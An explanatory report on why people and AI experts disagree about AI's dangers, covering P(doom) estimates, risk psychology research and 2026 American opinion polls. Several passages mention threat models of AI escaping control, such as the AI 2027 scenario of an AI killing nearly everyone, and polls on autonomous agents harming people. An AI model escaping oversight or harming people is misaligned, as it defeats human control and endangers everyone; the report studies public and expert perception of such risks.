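# Do the public and technologists underestimate the danger of accelerating technology? Risk attitudes, distrust and the politics of AI

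## What does it mean to underestimate a technology's danger?

People disagree about how to weigh a new technology's dangers against its benefits. Psychologists, economists and political scientists study how people judge these dangers, how much danger they will accept, and what they want governments to do about it. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, much of the argument has been about artificial intelligence (AI). Some critics think the public and the technology's makers see too little danger in its rapid development, while others think they see too much.

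Accelerationists hold that companies should develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible and with few restraints. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", among them. Those who urge caution want developers to slow down, pause or work under strict safeguards. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make present-day AI possible, and Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable systems. Their opponents call them "doomers" or "decels" (short for "decelerationists"), neither of which is a neutral term.

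Many people belong to neither camp. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that people combine views on AI's abilities, corporate power and the open release of models in ways that no two-sided scheme captures. The paper is about a different divide, between researchers worried about present harms and researchers worried about extinction, but its argument applies here too.

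AI is this report's main case for two reasons. First, nobody could reverse the worst outcome that people fear from it, which would fall on billions who never agreed to the risk. When a drug or a bridge fails, by contrast, investigators can count the victims and regulators can withdraw the drug or close the bridge. Second, well-informed people disagree widely about how likely the worst outcome from AI is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe from under 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

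Such an estimate is called P(doom), the probability that a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions of a comparable catastrophe vary. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of caution, refers to extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes". A large 2023 survey of AI researchers included a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Someone who expects machines to sideline humanity without killing it will give a low probability for extinction and a high one for the survey's question, so two people with different figures may not disagree.

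### Four things inside the word "optimist"

An optimist about AI may expect its abilities to grow quickly, expect them to do little harm, accept risks that others refuse, or trust the people in charge. A person can hold any one of these views without the rest.

A person can be right about how fast a technology improves and still misjudge what follows from it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, reviewed 421 people's predictions about 2025. Their median forecast was fairly close on most of five tests of AI ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected a top score of 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to be earning revenue at a combined rate of $16 billion a year, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical,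 biological, radiological and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high", which it did.

Psychologists use the term "risk perception" for a person's beliefs about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A harm can seem unlikely but severe. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that AI experts and registered US voters both rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as less likely than economic or ethical risks, such as lost privacy, but considerably worse if they occurred. A respondent who tells a pollster that the risk is "high" could mean that the harm is likely or that it would be severe.

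Risk attitude, unlike risk perception, is how willing a person is to accept a risk of a given size for a given benefit. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that he might accept a probability of catastrophe as high as 0.02 in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this number his "Faust parameter", and some readers mistook it for his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had not given one. He then made an estimate for the narrower question of whether the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction, and also arrived at about 2%. The matching figures make the two easier to confuse, but the first is the risk he might accept and only the second is an estimate of the danger.

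Psychologists have made the same distinction. In *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (1997), Elke Weber and Richard Milliman asked whether people who choose differently from one situation to the next have changed their taste for risk or only their view of which option is riskier. Weber later summarized the evidence in *Personality and risk taking*, writing that people do differ in their willingness to take a risk as they perceive it, but that these differences are smaller and less systematic than the differences in what they perceive. If this holds for AI, most of the disagreement is about what will happen. But the research did not address human extinction, so it is only suggestive for AI.

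The remaining factor is trust in whoever manages the technology. According to eNCA, Elon Musk and OpenAI's other early backers set up the company partly because they feared that Google would come to control AI and did not trust Google with it. Amodei later left OpenAI because he thought it took the danger too lightly, and he co-founded Anthropic. Distrust of the people already building AI helps explain why people who saw great danger in it chose to build it themselves.

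### Same odds, different choices

Suppose that Anna and Ben both put P(doom) at 5%, the median answer among the 1,321 AI researchers whose replies Kauk reports. They also expect the same cures and the same prosperity if all goes well. Anna would go ahead, because she thinks a 95% chance of such a future is worth the risk. Ben would stop, because he thinks no benefit justifies a 5% chance of losing everything. They agree on the facts about AI but differ in risk attitude, so learning more facts might not settle their disagreement.

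In real disputes, what looks like a greater tolerance for risk may partly reflect a belief in greater benefits. Fortune (2025) quoted Bengio as calling even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction "not acceptable". Aaronson, who put the risk at about 2%, favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution, so the two seem to differ on how much risk is acceptable. But Aaronson also gave a similar or even higher probability to the AI race playing a central part in saving humanity. Someone who doubted that would find the same risk much harder to justify.

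The dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, by contrast, is mostly about forecasts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and then looked for where opposing arguments conflict. Both LeCun and Yampolskiy treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects very capable AI to arrive gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he thinks a failure on that scale would allow no second attempt.

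The pattern held across the podcast. Koçak and colleagues compared some 7,500 pairs of opposed arguments about existential risk and traced about 40% of the underlying disagreements to beliefs about cause and effect, 26% to forecasts, and only 11% to values. The values figure probably deserves caution, because the guests left more than 40% of their value judgments unspoken and the models had to infer them. Two people who agree that extinction is unacceptable may also differ over how large a chance of it they would accept, as Anna and Ben do.

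### Only a belief can be too low

Underestimating a danger means believing it is smaller than it is, or smaller than the evidence suggests. People can do this only through their beliefs, such as those about speed and harm. Trust can involve the same mistake, because trusting a company includes expecting it to keep its promises, and its record may prove that expectation wrong. Anna's willingness to gamble at 5% cannot be an underestimate, because it is not an estimate.

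A decision to take a risk can be open to criticism even if the person making it has estimated the danger correctly. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a dangerous model might kill. Häggström objects that this is unfair, and the objection holds whether or not Altman's private estimate of the risk is right.

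A risk attitude can also be inconsistent. Someone who accepts a 2% chance of extinction from one new model seems to have the same reason to accept it from the next. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release. Someone who would never accept a 50% chance of extinction therefore cannot consistently accept a 2% chance with every release.

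An estimate of a danger can also be lower than the evidence suggests without being lower than the actual danger. Häggström recounts that before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In their report, they judged this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test went ahead, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. An estimate of exactly zero would have been correct, but the evidence available in 1945 did not justify it. Because people can judge a future danger only by the evidence they have, it is fair to criticize an estimate for being lower than the evidence supported at the time, rather than for being lower than the danger turned out to be.

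### What a belief can be checked against

The clearest way to check for underestimation is to compare a past forecast with what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier contests. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the specialists 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports similar surprises on three other tests of AI. One miss would prove little, since unlikely things do happen, but four misses in the same direction are fair evidence that these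 people underestimated how fast AI would improve.

The better forecasters disagree about how likely extinction is, so other people cannot simply adopt their estimate. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had a correlation close to zero with their beliefs about long-term risk.

A second check is to compare expectations with observed harms, which works well when the harms are frequent. If people expect a hundred serious accidents a year and a thousand occur, they expected too few. Catastrophes are too rare to count this way, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. If one person puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, five years without disaster have a probability of about 95% on the first view and 99.95% on the second. Both people expected that outcome, so it should move a neutral observer only very slightly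 towards the lower estimate. The yearly chance may also change over time. Häggström thinks the models released by 2025 had caused no society-wide disaster mostly because they were not yet capable enough.

The remaining check is the judgment of better-informed people. It carries weight where experts have learned from their mistakes, as weather forecasters have. Experts have had no chance to do that with the arrival of human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that they necessarily lack a track record there, which makes it hard to tell whether to believe their probabilities. They also disagree too much for anyone simply to defer to them. The middle 90% of the researchers in Kauk's data gave answers between 0% and 70%. LeCun has spent years dismissing the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award, the highest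 honour in computing.

It is not obvious who counts as better informed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 41% of those less familiar with the term "scalable oversight" agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew it. The term refers to methods of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Studying the problem may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Selection can produce large gaps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40% and 60% from people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. The researchers' median on nearly the same question was 5%.

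If something has never happened, there are no past cases to check its estimated probability against. Bristow and colleagues note that some critics call P(doom) subjective and unscientific for this reason. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander still disagreed about it in November 2026. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, while Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, finds such scenarios far-fetched.

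They can, however, examine the steps. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one version, an AI spends months covering the land with factories and solar panels before it kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Confirmation of that ending would come too late to be useful, but people will be able to see whether much of what has to happen first does happen. They will also be able to see whether progress is gradual enough for countermeasures to keep up, as LeCun expects. Someone whose low estimate of the danger depends on slow progress needs a new reason to keep it if progress turns out to be fast, as does someone whose high estimate depends on a step that doesn't happen.

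## Why do people judge the risks of the same technology so differently?

Few people work through a scenario step by step before deciding how dangerous AI is. Since the late 1960s, when engineers wondered why the public accepted cars but feared nuclear power, social scientists have studied how people judge risks without such reasoning. Much of their research explains why one technology frightens people more than another. There is weaker evidence on why two people disagree about the same technology.

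### Dread and the unknown

The engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to study this question. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that societies had found by trial and error an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of older technologies. He compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with an estimate of its benefits in money. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those they could not avoid, such as electricity supply.

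The exact figure deserves little weight. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reexamined Starr's relationships and found that they depended too heavily on his assumptions and his handling of the data. People may also tolerate a death rate because they do not know about it. But if Starr was even roughly right about choice, his finding matters for AI. A person who asks a chatbot for advice has chosen to take the risk of bad advice, but nobody has chosen to face a catastrophe caused by another person's model.

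For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon, mostly members of the League of Women Voters, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. The participants also rated each one on nine qualities, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether scientists understand it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly. Psychologists call this the psychometric method.

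The ratings tended to rise and fall together in two groups, which Slovic called "dread" and "unknown" in *Perception of Risk* (1987). A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and high on unknown if it seems new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. League members and college students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. The laypeople did not think nuclear power killed many people in a normal year, so they seem to have been judging, in part, how bad an accident could be. People could disagree about AI in the same way if some count its victims so far and others think about the worst case.

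Later work supports the method more than it supports the two factors. For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024), Hussain, Mata and Wulff collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI. The nine qualities predicted 81.8% of the variation in average perceived risk. But one factor dominated, and newness and unfamiliarity were tied to dread at least as closely as to a separate factor. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found both of Slovic's factors, but for half of the risks, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third.

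People seem to judge AI by what it is used for, even though AI in general seems like something they should dread, since it is new and hard for any individual to control. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, a psychometric study of 17 tasks AI might perform, found that people wanted less AI involvement where they saw more risk (a standardized coefficient of −0.7) and more where the task seemed objective (0.8). *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found more support for AI that assists people, as in medical diagnosis, than for AI that replaces their judgment or threatens their liberties. Almost none of the empirical studies examined artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI at the centre of the argument about extinction.

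The psychometric results also provide little information about disagreement between people. Hussain and colleagues' 81.8% refers to differences between hazards after averaging everyone's answers, so people could disagree strongly about AI without changing that figure.

The two may be connected because people picture different things when they hear the same word. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that AI experts tended to see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" or a "controllable tool". Controllability was one of the nine original qualities, so these experts would put the same technology at opposite ends of that scale. This describes their disagreement well but does not explain how they came to picture AI so differently.

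### Liking a technology makes it seem safer

One reason people judge the same technology's risks differently is that some like it more than others. Ali Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who judged a technology's benefits to be high tended to judge its risks to be low, and that both judgments followed from how favourably they felt about it overall. Yet one might expect the riskier technologies still in use to be the more beneficial ones, because dangerous technologies that do little good tend not to survive. Slovic and his colleagues later gave the name "affect heuristic" to this mental shortcut of relying on feeling instead of analysis.

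Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested the idea in two experiments. In one, participants rated risks and benefits under time pressure, which left less room for analysis, and the inverse relationship grew stronger. In the other, participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described either the risk or the benefit of the technology as high or low. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, though the text contained no information about risk. Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2021 and found the same general pattern, except that reading that benefits were low did not make people judge the risks to be higher.

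The heuristic could push judgments about AI either way. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may come to think that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and someone who resents AI-generated art may come to think that it is likely to, though neither feeling is evidence about the risk.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit has appeared for many technologies, including gene technology and nuclear energy. For AI, the results are mixed. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a representative German survey in which perceived risk and benefit together explained over 96% of the variation in how people valued AI across many topics, with perceived benefit the stronger predictor. This could be because people's feelings about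 AI influence all their answers, or because people calmly weigh the risks against the benefits.

Some people see both large benefits and large risks in the same technology. In *Medical AI Use Intention Among Medical Students and Faculty*, a survey that included 141 medical students, those who saw greater benefits in medical AI also tended to see greater risks (a correlation of 0.24). Students who scored higher on AI literacy saw more of both, so knowledge may weaken the heuristic of judging beneficial things to be less risky, though one survey of this size is not enough to establish that. *Beyond Risk Reduction* cites a growing number of studies in which people rate AI as both highly beneficial and highly risky.

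### Optimism, scale and events without precedent

People also tend to think that bad things are more likely to happen to others than to themselves, which psychologists call optimism bias. Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they thought themselves more likely than their classmates to own a home and less likely to have a heart attack before age 40. Any one student might have been right, but students cannot, on average, be less at risk than their classmates.

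A representative survey of 1,029 Polish adults found a small bias of this kind for AI. In Uniwersytet SWPS's *To nie mnie zastąpi AI* ("AI won't replace me"), respondents rated the probability, from 0 to 100, that generative AI would harm various people's working or private lives. They rated the risk to an average person in their own city 1.2 points higher than the risk to themselves and those close to them, the risk to an average Polish citizen 2.4 points higher, and the risk to an average person in the world 3.7 points higher. Even the largest gap was only about a third of a standard deviation. Part of that gap may be accurate, because Poles might be less exposed than the average person in the world.

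Studies of work show the same pattern. In *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, Barrera Jiménez, Arroyo Barrigüete and Garrido Merchán (2025) surveyed 201 people recruited through social media, who expected AI to affect other people's jobs more than their own. The bias was smaller among those who knew more about AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that British and American workers also thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, although those motivated by status worried a good deal about their own jobs and less about society.

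Telling people that the danger is near may not change their minds much. In an experiment in March 2024, researchers gave Americans a text saying that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the political scientist Anil Menon concluded that beliefs about automation were "stubborn". But people whose beliefs are hard to change may still see a risk to their own jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, report that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

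Optimism bias should therefore lower people's estimates of harms that affect only some people, such as unemployment or fraud. It should have less effect on their estimates of extinction, because extinction would kill everyone and no one could expect to fare better than others.

With extinction, people have more trouble judging the size of the harm. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People may be similarly insensitive to the number of human deaths. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most thought the difference between the first two was larger than the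 difference between the last two. Someone who cares about future generations might reply that only extinction prevents all of them from existing. If people are insensitive to scale, they will worry less about extinction than its size would justify.

People can be just as insensitive to probability, which has the opposite effect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. A frightening outcome may therefore worry people nearly as much at one in ten thousand as at one in ten, which would make them worry more about AI than they would if they took the odds into account.

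People also judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate the frequency of 41 causes of death. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. Since nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, the shortcut should make one seem unlikely. Fiction complicates this, because people who have watched films about murderous machines can easily recall an example.

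A detailed story can also make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and then break off diplomatic relations with the United States. They asked another group how likely a break was for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, even though a break for any reason can't be less likely than a break that follows an invasion. The same effect could mislead readers of a scenario like *AI 2027*, since each added step makes the whole story less probable, however plausible it may feel.

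Dramatic warnings about AI do not seem to make people less concerned about its present harms. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, summarizes three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants worried more about present harms such as discrimination than about threats to humanity, and their concern about present harms stayed high after they read dramatic warnings.

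### Worldviews

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people disagree about risks mainly because they choose what to fear in ways that defend how they think society should be organized. They thought that explanations based on individual psychology missed this. Douglas had studied the Lele, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who faced many deadly diseases but concentrated on lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they linked to wrongdoing. The book's other main case was the American environmental movement, whose fear of pollution Douglas and Wildavsky traced to its distrust of large organizations.

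This theory predicts that individualists, who value markets and personal freedom, will be relaxed about new technology and worry about regulation. Egalitarians will fear technologies that enrich or empower a few. People who value hierarchy will accept a technology as long as they believe competent authorities control it. For AI, the theory predicts low concern among individualists and high concern among egalitarians.

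Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) tested a version of this on nanotechnology, which most of their roughly 1,800 American participants knew little about. They placed each person on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Some participants read only a brief definition, and others also read a balanced account of possible risks and benefits. People with different worldviews gave similar answers after reading only the definition. The fuller account made hierarchical individualists more favourable and egalitarian communitarians less so. Kahan calls this tendency to fit new facts to the values of one's group "cultural cognition". If people respond to information about AI in the same way, better public information could deepen the disagreement.

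The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that worldviews usually explained only around 5% to 10% of the variance in perceived risk. Critics also found the early questionnaires unreliable, with many people agreeing with statements from rival worldviews. Kahan replied that his two scales measured worldviews more consistently, and that a small share of explained variance can still matter. If a worldview explains 9% of the variance, its correlation with perceived risk is 0.3. With normally distributed scores, about 60% of people in the upper half of the worldview scale would be in the upper half for perceived risk, compared with 40% of those in the lower half. So even a small share can put majorities on opposite sides, as Kahan's reply suggests, but a person's worldview would still be a poor guide to what that person thinks.

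The evidence on AI only partly fits the theory. According to *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023) found that individualists were more positive about AI, as the theory predicts, but that egalitarians saw more benefits in it, contrary to the theory. Findings on political orientation also conflict. *LLMs for health* (2026) found that people on the left saw more risk in asking chatbots about health than people on the right did, but *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which conservatives were more worried about AI.

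Rafe and colleagues present their results as support for cultural theory. They sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group, "Concerned Pragmatists", made up 42.8% of the sample, and "Extreme Alarm" made up another 29.1%. Groups that were more concerned about AI also considered local driving hazards, such as speeding, more serious.

This is weak support, because the survey did not measure worldviews. Douglas and Wildavsky expected people to fear different things depending on their values, but these respondents tended to fear everything more or everything less. A general tendency to worry, or a habit of choosing the strongest answer on a questionnaire, would explain that more simply.

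National culture may matter as well. Dong and Conway (2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and care workers. They could predict differences between countries from the human qualities people thought a job required and how far people thought AI could have those qualities.

### Measuring the willingness to take risks

All these theories concern what people believe about a danger, but economists have tried to measure risk attitude separately. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2011) used a German survey in which about 22,000 people rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were, in general, to take risks. Women and older people rated themselves less willing on average. To check whether the answers matched behavior, the researchers asked 450 other people the same question and then offered them a choice between a sure payment and a lottery,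 with real money at stake. Those who called themselves more willing to take risks chose the lottery more often.

The survey also asked about driving, finance, sport, careers and health. People's answers in any two areas typically had a correlation of about 0.5, so those who take risks in one area tend to take them in another, with many exceptions. Weber's earlier work suggests that some of the exceptions may come from how people see each risk. Ann-Renée Blais and Weber (2006) designed a questionnaire on which people report how likely they are to do something risky, how risky they think it is and what they expect to gain. A skier who avoids the stock market may think that skiing is safer or more rewarding.

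People's attitudes to AI are related to their general tolerance for risk. *AI Where It Matters* (2025), a survey of 860 software developers, found that the more risk-tolerant half were more open to AI's help and used it more. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online survey in which researchers attributed the difference partly to women's greater risk aversion (a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same average result) and partly to their greater exposure to AI's effects.

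That finding makes it harder to separate perception from attitude, since a dislike of gambles should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. People who dislike gambles may look harder for what could go wrong. Or many people may hear "How risky is AI?" as "How much does AI's risk bother you?", in which case surveys of perceived risk have been measuring both perception and attitude. Neither the general question nor the questions about driving and finance are about a gamble with everyone's life, so a high score on them is poor evidence that someone would accept even a small chance of extinction.

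## How much danger does the public see in AI?

Most Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI, and in September 2026 nearly three quarters were concerned that it could threaten human survival. People in several Asian countries are much more optimistic. Few pollsters have asked people how likely they think a catastrophe is, so most polls measure how people feel about AI rather than how much danger they see.

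### Concern about human survival

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked American adults how concerned they were "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Among respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, adds the first two figures and concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair if even a tiny risk counts. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could be very concerned, as could someone who puts it at one in two, because everyone would die. Comparing the 73% with AI researchers' median estimate of 5% therefore doesn't show which group sees more danger.

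Journalists can further blur the difference between believing there is a risk and feeling afraid. In a Politico poll from the same month, 63% of Americans saw a risk that AI could end humanity. The Express Tribune reported it as *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and Common Dreams as *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, Landymore (2026) published *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. A person can see a risk without being terrified of it.

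Quinnipiac's survival question also didn't specify how AI would do the damage. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose harm by autonomous AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, similarly reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about misuse. So many of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments using AI. Quinnipiac's poll also followed widely discussed warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the concern may fade as those warnings leave the news.

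### More harm than good

Roser compared five American surveys that recruited people at random. He left out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up to answer, because they can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a random sample, the figure was 3%.

In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the question. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one of the five, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked whether people felt more anxious or more hopeful in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is not one of Roser's five.

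| Survey, 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June, 3,488 adults (from Roser) | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% | 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm than good in daily life: 53% | More good than harm: 34% | None |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July, 1,320 adults | Negative impact: 39% | Positive impact: 18% | 35% |
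| Navigator Research, October | More anxious than hopeful: 40% | More hopeful than anxious: 27% | 26% |

Pew's 9% probably understates how many people think well of AI, because a person can expect more good than harm from it without feeling "excited". Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, which pushed people with mixed views to one side or the other. People with milder feelings may also choose "concerned". When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults pick any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, more chose "cautious" (54%) than "concerned" (47%).

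Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In an October 2026 Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, which Roser also includes, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Opinion of AI has become more negative over several years, but perhaps not during 2026. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, compared with more than five to one now. Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that recognize speech or pictures, which may have sounded less worrying. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll expected more harm than good from AI in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. By September the figure was practically the same, at 53%.

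Annenberg's two surveys are better evidence of stability, because 1,241 people answered both. In February and March, 42% of the sample expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, and in June and July 39% did, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the same people, opposition to new data centers in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the surveys could detect a change in opinion.

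But the Annenberg survey finished in July, before the September warnings, and fear of the worst outcomes may have changed separately. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll taken on 18–21 September. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed. Some people also seem to feel more strongly about AI than before. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share who were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

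### Too fast

Americans agree more about AI's speed than about its effects. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research center NORC at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent of respondents, including majorities of both parties, thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and only 8% thought it was too slow, so accelerationists have very little public support on this point.

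Other pollsters got higher figures. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% held that view in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that made registered voters choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. The question didn't let them say that the current pace was fine, so some of them would presumably have been among the quarter who were satisfied with the pace in AP-NORC's poll.

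Polls by Quinnipiac and CBS News both found that more people want to slow AI than stop it. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, and 47% wanted them to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. People who say AI is moving "too fast" don't necessarily think it is dangerous, since someone might want a slower pace only so that workers have time to retrain.

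### Which harms come first, and who worries most

Across its two surveys, Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 parts of life. Medical research was the only one where more people expected a good effect than a bad one (57% against 16%). Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected a bad effect and 6% a good one. Children's safety online and jobs came next, with 61% and 58% expecting a bad effect.

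When Navigator asked people to pick their top two concerns from a list, 44% picked safety and security, 35% the economy and 35% effects on society, such as fake content and dependence on AI. The safety category combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so we can't tell how many people chose it because they feared extinction.

People are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than on the country, as research on optimism bias would suggest. In a Fox News poll from April, voters who thought AI hurt the national economy outnumbered those who thought it helped by 15 points, but the gap was only four points (30% to 26%) when they considered their own lives (Balara, 2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 49% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 35% thought so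 for the average American. Optimism bias can't explain this second gap, because respondents weren't comparing anyone with themselves. They may have been thinking of harms, such as unreliable news, that damage a country more than they damage any one person in it.

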